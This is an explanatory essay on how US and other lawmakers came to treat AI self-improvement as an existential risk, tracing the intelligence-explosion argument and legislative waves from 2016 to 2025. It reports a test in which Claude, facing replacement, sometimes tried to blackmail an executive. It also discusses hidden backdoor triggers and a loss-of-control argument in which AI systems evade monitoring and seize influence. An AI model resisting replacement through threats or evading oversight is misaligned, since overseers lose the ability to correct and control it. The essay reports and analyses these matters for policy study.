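# How lawmakers came to treat AI as an existential risk and turned to AI self-improvement

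## AI self-improvement, existential risk and how legislatures take up an issue

In 2026, members of the US Congress and some legislators in other countries began to speak of artificial intelligence (AI) as a threat to human survival. Several of them wrote bills about AI self-improvement, the use of AI systems to develop more capable AI systems. Computer scientists had discussed that possibility since the 1950s, mostly among themselves. Explaining how it reached legislatures requires terms from AI research, where the worry began, and from political science, which studies why lawmakers take up some problems and not others.

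### Existential and catastrophic risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. The US Congress defined the term more narrowly in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022. As Pielke notes in *Global Existential Risks*, the act defines it as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. The act's text on GovInfo requires reports with expert estimates of the cumulative risk over the next 30 years, but these provisions do not prohibit any activity.

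Most AI statutes use the lower threshold of catastrophic risk, which legislators define by deaths, injuries or money. The standard example is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53). It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, according to the text reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). An earlier version, which a California Assembly committee analysed, set the casualty threshold at more than 100 people.

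Legislators can work with a figure like 50. They can bargain over it, as the Californians did, developers can plan around it, and courts can check whether it has been reached. None of this is possible with human extinction. There are no past cases from which to estimate its frequency, and no regulator would survive to impose a fine. The death of everyone alive would also be some 160 million times the toll at which the Californian definition begins. Lawmakers who want to reduce an existential risk therefore have to regulate something that comes earlier, such as a capability, a safety procedure or a kind of research. SB 53 does this to a limited extent, since its definition also names certain conduct by a model. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that this conduct includes evading the control of the model's developer or user. The 2026 bills go further and focus on AI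 self-improvement itself.

### From writing code to building a successor

AI self-improvement comes in degrees. At the low end, an AI system writes code that researchers check and use. Further up, a person sets the question for an experiment, and the system writes the test, monitors the run and analyses the results. Beyond that, the system chooses research directions, which means judging which questions deserve scarce computing power and which results to trust. At the far end, it designs and trains its own successor with no human in the process, which is recursive self-improvement in the strict sense. An outsider could in principle measure automated AI research, meaning AI research and engineering done by AI systems, at each of these stages.

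The low end of AI self-improvement is already ordinary practice. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic attributed more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026 to its Claude models. It also described a project in which Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety and designed every experiment, though people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models. Anthropic believes large gaps remain in Claude's ability to choose goals.

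Writers define "recursive self-improvement" differently, which matters once the phrase enters a bill. The philosopher Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, applies it to everything from cases where people still do almost all of the work to cases where AI does all of it. Anthropic reserves it for a system that develops its successor fully autonomously. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a paper from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, avoid using the phrase as a category. They distinguish "automated AI R&D", any use of AI to speed up research and development, from "fully automated AI R&D". A ban based on Ord's definition would outlaw routine work at the leading AI companies, while one based on Anthropic's would outlaw something that the company said in June 2026 it had not yet reached.

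### The argument from self-improvement to loss of control

People worried about machines taking control long before the technology existed. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas, quotes Alan Turing's expectation in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and at some stage take control. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime code-breaking, described a way this could happen. In *The Scientist Speculates* (Good, 1962), he imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a baby, then of "the baby Newton", and finally teaching the machine how it was built and asking it to design a larger and more economical one.

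Three years later, Good (1965) published the version that people still cite, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines, which could design still better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

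Good wrote in the first sentence of his paper that human survival depends on the *early* construction of such a machine, so he was not calling for a halt. He added that the machine would be the last invention people need make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Quotations often omit this condition, but it appears in the fuller wording on the e-book service Bookmate. He also thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, according to a line in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*. He was wrong about the date, but his argument does not depend on it.

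Good's argument concerns capability. Later writers extended it to loss of control, where people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) is a recent statement of the extended argument. Its authors include staff of OpenAI and Anthropic and the academic computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The argument has the following steps.

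1. AI systems take over most of the work of AI research, and eventually all of it, including the choice of what to study. *Critics dispute the last part.*
2. Developers can run many copies of such a system, so the research workforce at one company grows from thousands of people to the equivalent of millions. *This assumes expert-level systems that cost about as much to run as today's.*
3. The larger workforce builds better systems, which enlarge the workforce again, and the gains outrun the growing difficulty of research. *Disputed, and the centre of the technical debate.*
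4. Human oversight falls behind, because people do less of the work themselves and have more to check in less time. *Disputed in part, since AI can also help with checking.*
5. At least one system in the chain acts on aims that its developers did not intend, and evades monitoring or passes those aims to its successors. *Disputed.*
6. Such systems gain enough influence over the world that people cannot recover control. At the extreme, humanity is marginalised or dies out. *Disputed.*

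Research gets harder as the easy ideas run out, so a much larger workforce might only keep progress steady. Chan, Winter and their co-authors express the balance between growing difficulty and added effort as r, the returns to research effort. If r is below 1, progress slows even after research is fully automated; at 1 it continues at the same rate, and above 1 it accelerates. They cite historical estimates by Ho and Whitfill with central values between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI. If r stayed in that range and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half.

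Both conditions are far from certain. Chan and colleagues describe their data as limited and their modelling assumptions as stylised. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and the little evidence available suggests that better software alone could not produce an explosion if experiments have to grow along with the largest models, which remains an open question. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* adds a route through the wider economy, in which higher output pays for further research, so its condition for explosive growth depends on more than one laboratory's software.

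Ord works through the mathematics and ends up more sceptical of the most extreme outcome. The usual starting point is an equation for the growth of technology, dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β). A is the level of technology (for AI, its computational efficiency), L is research labour, δ is the productivity of each researcher, λ discounts for researchers duplicating one another's work, and β is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Once AI systems do the research, labour equals computing power (C) times efficiency, so L = CA. Substituting this into the equation gives A an exponent of 1 + λ − β. If λ is larger than β, the exponent exceeds 1 and A reaches infinity at a finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity.

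Nobody expects literal infinity, but Ord objects to the shape of the curve. Other equations, such as dA/dt = A log A, produce growth faster than any exponential without reaching infinity at a finite date. A true singularity would require the time for each cycle of the feedback loop to shrink towards zero, and large training runs currently take three months or more. Ord still thinks recursive self-improvement could be extremely dangerous well short of a singularity, because it would speed up the creation of risks relative to the work of reducing them, and because one unaligned system could corrupt all of its successors. He lists legislation among the responses that might be warranted.

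It is not yet clear from measurements whether AI progress is speeding up. Fist and colleagues report that Anthropic's benchmarking suggests its Mythos models are on a steeper trend, but the independent research group Epoch AI had found no recent speed-up as of August 2026.

Oversight could fail even without an intelligence explosion, so the argument does not depend on r. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes an "oversight gap" between the oversight that research needs and the oversight it gets. Automation widens the gap when people lose hands-on knowledge of the code or when systems produce more than anyone can review. It narrows the gap when AI systems leave logs that people can audit, or when other AI systems monitor them continuously, which few human employees would accept. Nobody yet knows which effect is larger.

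A different objection to the final step is that skill at research need not turn into power over the world. Factories, supply chains and clinical trials do not speed up just because research does, and Anthropic observes that more intelligence cannot make elections happen sooner than a constitution allows. People who take the danger seriously answer that a system operating freely on computer networks would not need factories at first. This part of the argument rests mainly on judgement, and experts disagree. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks, but academics doubted explosive growth more than staff of the leading companies did. The sample is small and probably over-represents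 people who find the subject important, since the interviewers had invited 182 researchers and recruited some of them through their publications on it.

### Why the subject is hard for law

Product law gives legislators a convenient time to act, when a company puts something on the market. AI self-improvement mostly happens earlier, through internal use, which means a developer's use of a model inside the company before or without public release. Some of it may never lead to a product. Seventeen of the 25 researchers in the interviews expected companies or governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research abilities for themselves. The most common reason was that selling such a system would also speed up rivals. Others said that investors who want revenue push companies to sell.

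Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain why a rule that applies only once a model is released misses so much. Inside a company, a model often runs with fewer safeguards than the version customers use, and it may have access to private code and permission to start training runs. It also changes continuously, so a one-time assessment is soon outdated. Because internal use is not visible in the market, even a regulator with the power to demand information may not know whom to ask.

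A comparison of laws and bills from 2025 found gaps in how each treats AI systems that companies use internally. Enforcement of the federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, then a bill before Congress, would apply only to systems that a company released, although its sponsors wanted evaluators to look for loss-of-control scenarios. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do address internal use, but leave key terms such as "extensively" undefined. According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), it is an open question whether the European Union's AI Act covers internal use at all.

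Even legislators who could see inside the companies would have no threshold to write into law. Researchers have proposed ways to measure automation, and Anthropic publishes some figures, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that the company has not proposed a level at which those figures would trigger limits. A threshold of fifty deaths is arbitrary, but everyone can understand it. Nobody has yet proposed a comparable threshold for the share of AI research that machines may do.

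### How an issue gets a legislature's time

A legislature can attend to only a few of the problems people bring to it. Political scientists use the term "agenda setting" for the process that determines which problems get attention, and two American models of it are useful here.

John Kingdon developed his account of how issues reach the political agenda in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), from interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. He described three largely independent streams. In the problem stream, a crisis, a statistic or a complaint persuades officials that a condition needs action. In the policy stream, specialists draft and revise proposals, often for years before anyone wants them. The political stream includes elections, the public mood and pressure from organised interests. Occasionally a recognised problem, a ready proposal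 and political will coincide for a short period, which Kingdon called a policy window. "Policy entrepreneurs", who commit time and reputation to a proposal, try to join the streams before the window closes.

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones observed in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) that policy on most subjects barely moves for long periods and then changes in a burst. During the quiet periods, a small circle of agencies, committees and industries controls a subject and sustains a favourable image of it. Civilian nuclear power was one of their main cases. Its image changed from progress to danger, opponents took their case to new venues such as courts and state governments, and the old circle lost control.

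If Kingdon's model fits AI, there should be an incident or announcement that turned a speculative worry into a recognised problem, bill text that specialists had drafted beforehand, and particular people who brought that text to congressional offices. The opportunity to legislate should also be temporary. If Baumgartner and Jones are right, lawmakers should shift from describing AI as an industry to promote to describing it as a hazard to contain, and committees and state legislatures that had left the subject to others should take it up. Attention should jump rather than rise in step with the technology.

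Both models are difficult to apply to events this recent, because a window or a burst is easy to identify after a law has passed but much harder to identify while the outcome is open. The models also explain attention to a danger without showing whether the danger is real, since lawmakers can converge on a genuine threat or an exaggerated one through the same process.

### The path of a US bill

The first visible sign that Congress has taken up an issue is usually a bill. A member of the House or the Senate introduces it, and the chamber refers it to one or more committees. A committee may hold hearings, amend the text and send it to the floor for a vote, but committees take no action on most bills. Both chambers must pass identical text, and in the Senate it usually takes 60 votes to end debate. The president then signs or vetoes the bill, and Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds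 vote in each chamber. Bills that have not become law when the two-year Congress ends lapse, and their sponsors have to introduce them again.

Any member of Congress can introduce a bill without support from colleagues. Members introduce thousands in every Congress, and a few per cent become law. A new bill on AI self-improvement is therefore good evidence that the sponsor's office is paying attention to the issue, but only weak evidence that other members agree. Cosponsors, especially from the other party, are somewhat stronger evidence of support. A committee vote is stronger still, because it obliges other members to take a position.

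## Earlier waves of legislative attention to AI, 2016 to 2025

The idea of self-improving AI reached the US government a decade before the bills of 2026. In October 2016 White House officials described a process in which AI systems develop better AI systems until people lose control or die out, and they advised that this possibility should have little effect on policy. Legislators mostly agreed. They returned to AI in 2023 and again in 2025, and each time the trigger, the people giving warnings and the dangers they listed were different. Congress did not pass a law to prevent a loss of control in any of these periods.

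### 2016 to 2018: a question for science fiction

Visible technical progress prompted the first wave of attention. When Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, opened what he called the first congressional hearing on AI, he pointed to speech recognition, self-driving cars and the victory of IBM's Watson computer on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, according to his office's *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*. Meanwhile, well-known figures outside Congress had got people talking about superintelligence, an AI system that outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had published a book on it in 2014, and Elon Musk had compared building AI to "summoning the demon".

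The Obama White House held four workshops on AI in 2016, one of them on safety and control, and published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* that October. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had been warning about superintelligence for years, quoted the report's key passage at length in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016). In it, officials described the "intelligence explosion" much as Good had in 1965 and named human extinction as its worst outcome. They concluded that such long-term concerns "should have little impact on current policy".

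Their first reason was that private-sector experts agreed that general AI, meaning a system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks, was at least decades away. Their second was that the government should do almost the same things whether or not the fears were justified: deal with present problems of security, privacy and safety, and fund research on the longer term.

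The second reason was sound as long as the first one held. Reliable software is useful against both near and distant dangers. But the overlap ends once AI systems start doing AI research inside a company, because nobody can monitor that research through rules for self-driving cars or biased lending software. The officials asked researchers which milestones would signal that general AI was near. Some suggested success at broader and less structured tasks, such as a robot that can do all the housework a person can. Others looked for a single method that could replace several, or for a solution to a technical problem such as transferring what a system has learned to new tasks. The officials did not list automated AI research among the milestones.

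Hibbard (2016), in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, suspected that the officials had knowingly understated AI's impact to avoid alarming the public. The responses they had received from outside suggest a simpler explanation. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's scientific society, told them that most AI researchers were sceptical of superintelligence. The US Chamber of Commerce called fears of rogue AI hypothetical, and a writer for the Niskanen Center, a think tank, said doomsday scenarios belonged in novels and "high-school debate clubs". Bostrom's institute at Oxford took the danger seriously but asked for research, such as work on how to build systems that do not resist interruption. In Kingdon's terms, the policy stream was close to empty, so even an official who believed in the danger would have found little to do about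 it except fund scientists.

Cruz held his hearing on 30 November 2016 with witnesses from Microsoft, OpenAI, NASA, Carnegie Mellon University and a cancer hospital. His prepared remarks covered health care, transport, growth, privacy and the prospect of losing the lead to China or Russia. In discussion, according to the Computing Research Association's *Senate Committee Examines the "Dawn of Artificial Intelligence"* (2016), he also invoked Skynet, the murderous computer network of the *Terminator* films, and asked whether Musk's worry about the demon was justified. The witnesses agreed that there was no imminent threat, but they also thought it was time to start thinking about the issue. Andrew Moore of Carnegie Mellon compared current systems to "idiot savants".

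Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the senators that general AI might be "ten to a hundred years away". According to The Register's *American supremacy, space, liability, funding, openness* (2016), he thought it more important to answer the questions that people could answer now, and the discussion moved on to who pays when a machine makes a mistake and to prejudice hidden in training data. Moore said that the shortage of trained workers kept him awake at night.

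The closest anyone came to discussing self-improvement was one sentence in the written testimony of Eric Horvitz, who ran Microsoft's research laboratory in Redmond. In *Reflections on the Status and Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2016) noted fears that smart systems might modify themselves and "shift their own operating parameters and machinery". He treated this as a research topic and moved on to software verification. A year earlier, he had told the BBC that he did not expect people to lose control of AI. Gizmodo cited that remark on the eve of the hearing in *Ted Cruz, Notable Human Man, Launches Investigation*.

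Two subcommittees of the House Science Committee took up general AI more directly on 26 June 2018. Their staff wrote that the hearing's purpose was to understand the difference between narrow and general intelligence, and OpenAI sent Brockman again. In *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*, he said that the company, then a non-profit, aimed for general AI that benefits all of humanity, and he defined such AI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

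At the hearing recorded in the House Science Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Barbara Comstock, the Virginia Republican in the chair, quoted Musk's claim that AI was a fundamental risk to the existence of civilisation and asked whether people might one day lose control of their machines. She soon answered that general AI was "decades away", that the idea sounded far-fetched, and that her constituents cared about "less existential issues" such as cybersecurity, privacy and jobs. She then turned to a bill on preparing workers for AI. Daniel Lipinski, the senior Democrat, was more cautious, saying that Congress would probably have to deal with the questions raised in science fiction and needed to be ready.

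British parliamentarians reached similar conclusions. In October 2016, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee thought it too soon for sector-wide rules and proposed a standing commission to study the ethics of AI. In April 2018, a House of Lords committee observed that AI was far more mundane than popular portrayals suggested. It opposed blanket regulation and suggested five principles for a voluntary code, the last of which was that nobody should give AI the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive human beings.

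Little legislation followed, and none of it concerned loss of control. Robohub's *White House releases reports focusing on opportunities and challenges of AI* (2016) pointed out that the Obama administration had not asked for broad regulation. The administration followed up with a White House study of automation and the job market. In August 2018, Congress created a National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence through the annual defence act. The commission reported in 2021 that the United States was unprepared to compete with China. Cruz had raised the same concern in 2016, and it outlasted everything else in the first wave.

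### 2023 and 2024: extinction enters the hearing room

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. Members of Congress and their constituents could try these systems themselves, unlike the earlier systems whose achievements had impressed Cruz. Within days of GPT-4's release, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter calling on all laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not pause. Musk signed the letter, as did Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known academics in the field.

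The laboratories did not pause. On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Its chairman, Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, quoted Altman as having once written that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman might have had in mind the effect on jobs. Altman discussed jobs in his answer, and another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, pointed out that employment was probably not Altman's worst fear and that he had not yet told the senators what was. Altman then said that his worst fear was that the industry would do significant harm to the world, and that if the technology went wrong it could go "quite wrong".

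A sympathetic senator had interpreted an extinction warning as a familiar economic problem. Two weeks later, the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a warning that was harder to misunderstand, a single sentence calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Altman, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, Bengio, and Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to speak freely about the danger. In the first wave, company witnesses had reassured legislators about a fear that came from outside the industry, but now the people building the systems said they shared it.

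Some critics questioned the motives behind these warnings. At the May hearing Altman had proposed a federal agency to license the most capable models, which could burden small competitors more than OpenAI. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who doubted the extinction argument, accused the heads of the leading laboratories of stoking fear to obtain rules that suited them. The charge of self-interest fits Altman better than Hinton, who had given up his position at Google, or Bengio, who worked at a university, and a self-interested warning can still be true. But legislators who disliked regulation could still use the charge to answer the companies' testimony.

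Bengio, Russell and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, testified before Blumenthal's subcommittee on 25 July (Hendrix, 2023, in *Transcript*). Amodei focused on the risk that within two or three years AI might help people without specialist training make biological weapons, a danger senators could grasp more easily. In September Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, published a framework for licensing advanced models, which they later set aside for a narrower bill on testing. The Senate held two hearings on AI on 12 September, the day before a larger event (Miller, 2023, in *Transcript*).

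That event was the first of nine AI Insight Forums, which Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, organised with a Democratic and two Republican colleagues. The forums took place behind closed doors, so the public knows them mainly from what participants said afterwards. Musk told the senators that AI could do good but might also destroy civilisation (Edgerton, 2023, *Elon Musk tells senators AI is a double-edged sword*). The forum of 6 December dealt explicitly with "doomsday scenarios". Others covered jobs, elections, copyright and national security.

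#### The executive order and its compute threshold

President Biden acted before Congress did, with an executive order on 30 October 2023. The order used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War that gives the president powers over industry, to make developers report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A company with 10,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would need more than nine months to reach that threshold. No developer had announced a model trained with that much computation when Biden signed the order. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower.

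Compute appealed to officials because they could check it before a model existed, whereas nobody can measure dangerousness in advance. Compute is a rough proxy for danger, since developers learn to get the same capability from less of it and a model's uses matter as well as its size. Unlike many later proposals, the order covered models that a company kept for internal use, because the duty began with training.

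The order also made loss of control a concern of federal policy. It defined the models of concern partly by whether they might evade human control through deception, and it required companies to report any tests of whether a model could replicate itself. Altman had suggested such a test in May. Self-replication differs from self-improvement, because a system can copy itself onto another computer without becoming more capable, and it can improve AI research without leaving its developer's computers. The order did not separately require companies to report how much of their research their AI systems were doing.

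Republicans objected to the order's legal basis as much as to its content. At a hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives, critics described the use of emergency powers in peacetime as overreach and probably illegal, and cited the attorneys general of 20 states who agreed. They added that AI was not a temporary emergency, so the new powers had no natural end. Even if the order was legal, it was politically weak because the next president could revoke it.

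Two days after Biden signed his executive order on AI, the British government opened a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including China, and the European Union signed a declaration that the most advanced models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or accidental. Loss of control was among the concerns it listed. The declaration was not binding, and its main legacy was two new safety institutes. Britain set up an AI Safety Institute to test models, and the United States announced its own within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

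#### What Congress made of the warnings

In May 2024 Schumer's group published the Senate roadmap, which set out its conclusions from the forums. The senators asked for at least $32 billion a year in government spending on AI research outside defence. They also noted that experts did not agree on a definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for what the 2016 officials had called general AI. They encouraged committees to settle on a definition, estimate how likely AGI was and how dangerous it would be, and then develop a policy. This was more than the officials had recommended in 2016, but it still left the committees to study the question.

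In the House, a bipartisan task force led by two California representatives, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Ted Lieu, published a report in December 2024. It made 89 recommendations in fifteen areas, which ranged from data privacy to agriculture but did not include loss of control over AI. The members favoured small steps through existing regulators because they thought Congress understood too little about AI to write a comprehensive law and should instead correct known harms as they appeared.

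Extinction had become a subject senators could discuss seriously, but neither chamber turned it into a bill that could pass. AI self-improvement, the mechanism behind much of the original worry, dropped almost entirely out of the discussion. The pause letter, the one-sentence statement and the Bletchley declaration all omit it. One reason is probably that officials could write rules about training compute, weapons and cyberattacks because they had measures or existing agencies for each. Also, the models of 2023 were doing little AI research.

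#### California's SB 1047

The most ambitious attempt to turn the warnings into law was SB 1047, a California bill. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced it in February 2024 with the backing of the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm. Most of the leading AI companies are headquartered in California, and taking the issue to the state's legislature was the kind of change of venue that Baumgartner and Jones describe.

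The bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down completely, and hire outside auditors. They would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. These harms included a model acting with limited human oversight and doing what would be a serious crime if a person did it. The bill contained nothing specific about self-improvement, but it would have required developers to assess the risks before using a covered model for anything beyond training and evaluating that model. Using the model to design a successor would therefore have required an assessment.

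The state Senate passed an early version in May by 32 votes to 1. Opposition grew over the summer. OpenAI, Google, Meta and venture capital firms argued that the bill would hold developers responsible for what other people did with their models and discourage companies from publishing models for anyone to download. Eight California Democrats in the US House asked the governor to veto it if it passed. Supporters, including Hinton, Bengio and Musk, answered that the companies had already promised to do most of what it required.

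In August, Wiener amended the bill to drop a proposed state agency and narrow the circumstances in which the attorney general could sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic, which had asked for many of the changes, then judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Both houses approved the final text by the end of the month.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He accepted that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, but he objected to regulating models by size and cost. He argued that a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous, and that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. He was right about small models, but that is a reason to cover more models rather than none. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a model was deployed in a high-risk setting. This assumed that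 the danger comes from deployment, while people who worry about self-improvement think it may come earlier. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a lighter law by the same senator.

### 2025: superintelligence as a prize

The third period began on 20 January 2025, when President Trump, on his first day back in office, revoked Biden's order, including its compute threshold and reporting duty. The same day, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones, apparently at much lower cost. Lawmakers who had worried about what AI might do began to ask whether China would develop advanced AI before the United States.

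On 11 February, Vice President JD Vance told governments at a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about opportunity, and that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". The summit was a successor to the one at Bletchley, but the hosts had dropped the word "safety" from its title. In June the Commerce Department renamed NIST's safety institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), though it continued to test models.

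The companies changed their message too. At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing in May, Altman and executives from Microsoft, the chip maker AMD and the cloud company CoreWeave urged a hands-off approach. Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* contrasts this with Altman's embrace of regulation two years earlier. Cruz, who now chaired the full committee, attacked European-style rules.

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The bill would have preempted, or overridden, those laws without setting federal rules to replace them. Supporters argued that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies. Opponents included Republican governors and attorneys general, musicians who feared imitation of their voices, and groups concerned with children's safety. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

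The margin of the Senate vote to strike the moratorium overstates how much senators agreed, because some who had supported the moratorium voted to strike it once it had clearly lost. Most of the public argument was about children, artists and the rights of states rather than extinction. But the vote left states free to regulate AI, and rules for the most advanced models had come closest to passing in state legislatures.

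#### The China committee's hearing of 25 June 2025

Six days before that vote, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on why American AI must lead. The chairman, John Moolenaar of Michigan, opened by declaring "a new Cold War" with AI at its centre. The hearing transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), shows that members of both parties brought up machines escaping human control, though neither the hearing's topic nor Moolenaar's opening had suggested they would. One member also asked about automated AI research.

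Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the senior Democrat, played a clip from *The Matrix* of humans fighting "a rogue AI army that has broken loose from human control". He said he was working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI systems to be aligned with human values and to obey the laws that apply to people. He also said that no developer, American or Chinese, should release one until "we know it is safe". In the same speech he said China would use AGI to surveil and suppress Americans, which is a different fear because it assumes that the AI obeys its owners.

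Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official representing an advocacy group called the AI Policy Network, tried to separate these fears by telling the committee that the country was in two races. The first was an ordinary contest with China for economic and military advantage. The second, towards superintelligence, was "humanity against time", because people might lose control of such a system whoever built it. Beall supported tighter export controls on chips for the first race. For the second, he wanted a classified programme to measure the risk of losing control and, if uncontrollable systems seemed imminent, a narrow dialogue with Beijing. He also mentioned that the builders of AI talked of "summoning the demon", a phrase Cruz had put to his witnesses in 2016, when they reassured him.

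Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expected what he called powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027. He described an experiment in which his company's model Claude, placed in a fictional firm and facing replacement, sometimes tried to blackmail the executive responsible. Anthropic had set up an extreme situation to provoke this, and Clark said nobody had seen it happen in the real world. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked whether he should be worried, and Clark said no, because American companies did such research and published it. Dunn then asked whether a Chinese system could behave one way for six months and then another way. Clark answered that somebody could build a hidden trigger for this into a model and that it was very hard to find, and Dunn replied that he was not sure he felt "a lot better".

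Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, then raised automated AI research, the subject of the later bills. He said he had learned that AI would soon be able to "conduct its own research and development" and write its own rules, sometimes in ways that people could not control. He asked how the United States could best harness this ability while keeping China from getting it. Clark called it both an opportunity and a challenge. He said "you wouldn't want an AI system that very occasionally tries to blackmail you" to design the next one, and that a country that neglected the safety of automated research would lose the race.

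Moran also asked what red line the Chinese must not cross. Beall said the point at which a system could build its own successors was "the very clear red line in which the danger starts", and he did not limit the danger to Chinese systems. Moran agreed that this was a critical red line and added that America had to win the race.

Nobody in the exchange resolved whether trying to automate AI research first was sensible policy. It would be if such research is a source of national power, but getting there first is no protection if automation is the point where people may lose control. Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, saw it as a source of power. He called for the urgency of the Manhattan Project and predicted that the first country with superintelligence would probably become the superpower of the century. Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, came closest to the view that it threatens human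 control. She asked what she called "a bit existential" a question, whether a loss of control by any state, "including our own", could create an independent AI actor that the whole world would have to deal with. Her time had run out, so she requested a written answer.

Clark denied that there was a trade-off. He told Dusty Johnson of South Dakota that cars sell better with airbags and that safe AI would sell better too. Johnson wanted to believe him but put the question to the third witness, the defence analyst Thomas Mahnken, who said that too much attention to safety could "absolutely" slow the country down. Clark's analogy works for faults that customers notice, but it is less convincing for risks inside a laboratory, where the buyer never sees the model. Clark was also speaking for a company with an interest in the outcome. When Ro Khanna of California asked about mandatory outside checks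 for high-risk uses, Clark thought it was too early to decide.

Lawmakers also discussed the moratorium on state AI laws. Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, worried about a patchwork of state laws, while Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, feared that Congress would lose the chance to learn from the states. Clark wanted a federal framework, but he wanted states to be able to act until there was one.

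The blogger thezvi, who follows AI policy closely, thought in *Congress Asks Better Questions* that the hearing was partly a real discussion of AGI, and that this was unusual for Congress. Members still spent more of the morning on chips, electricity and jobs. But AGI was no longer discussed only in a committee about China. On 17 September, the opening remarks at a House Oversight subcommittee hearing, *Shaping Tomorrow* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), cited both experts who expected AGI or a "singularity" within a few years and others who thought it decades away, if possible at all. In 2018 Comstock had presented only the second view, as settled fact. Later in September 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill to make developers submit advanced systems for federal testing.

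| Period | What set it off | Who carried the message | Which risks they named | What governments enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2018 | Progress in speech recognition, self-driving cars and game-playing systems; public warnings from Musk and Bostrom | White House officials, company research heads and academics, most of them reassuring | Jobs, liability, bias, privacy and foreign competition; superintelligence raised and set aside, with self-improvement described in the White House report | A US commission on AI and national security; no general AI law in the US or UK |
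| 2023–2024 | ChatGPT and GPT-4; the pause letter and the extinction statement | Laboratory chief executives, senior scientists and non-profits | Extinction, biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, alongside jobs and elections; self-replication, but hardly any mention of self-improvement | Biden's executive order with its compute threshold, and government testing institutes; no federal safety statute; SB 1047 vetoed |
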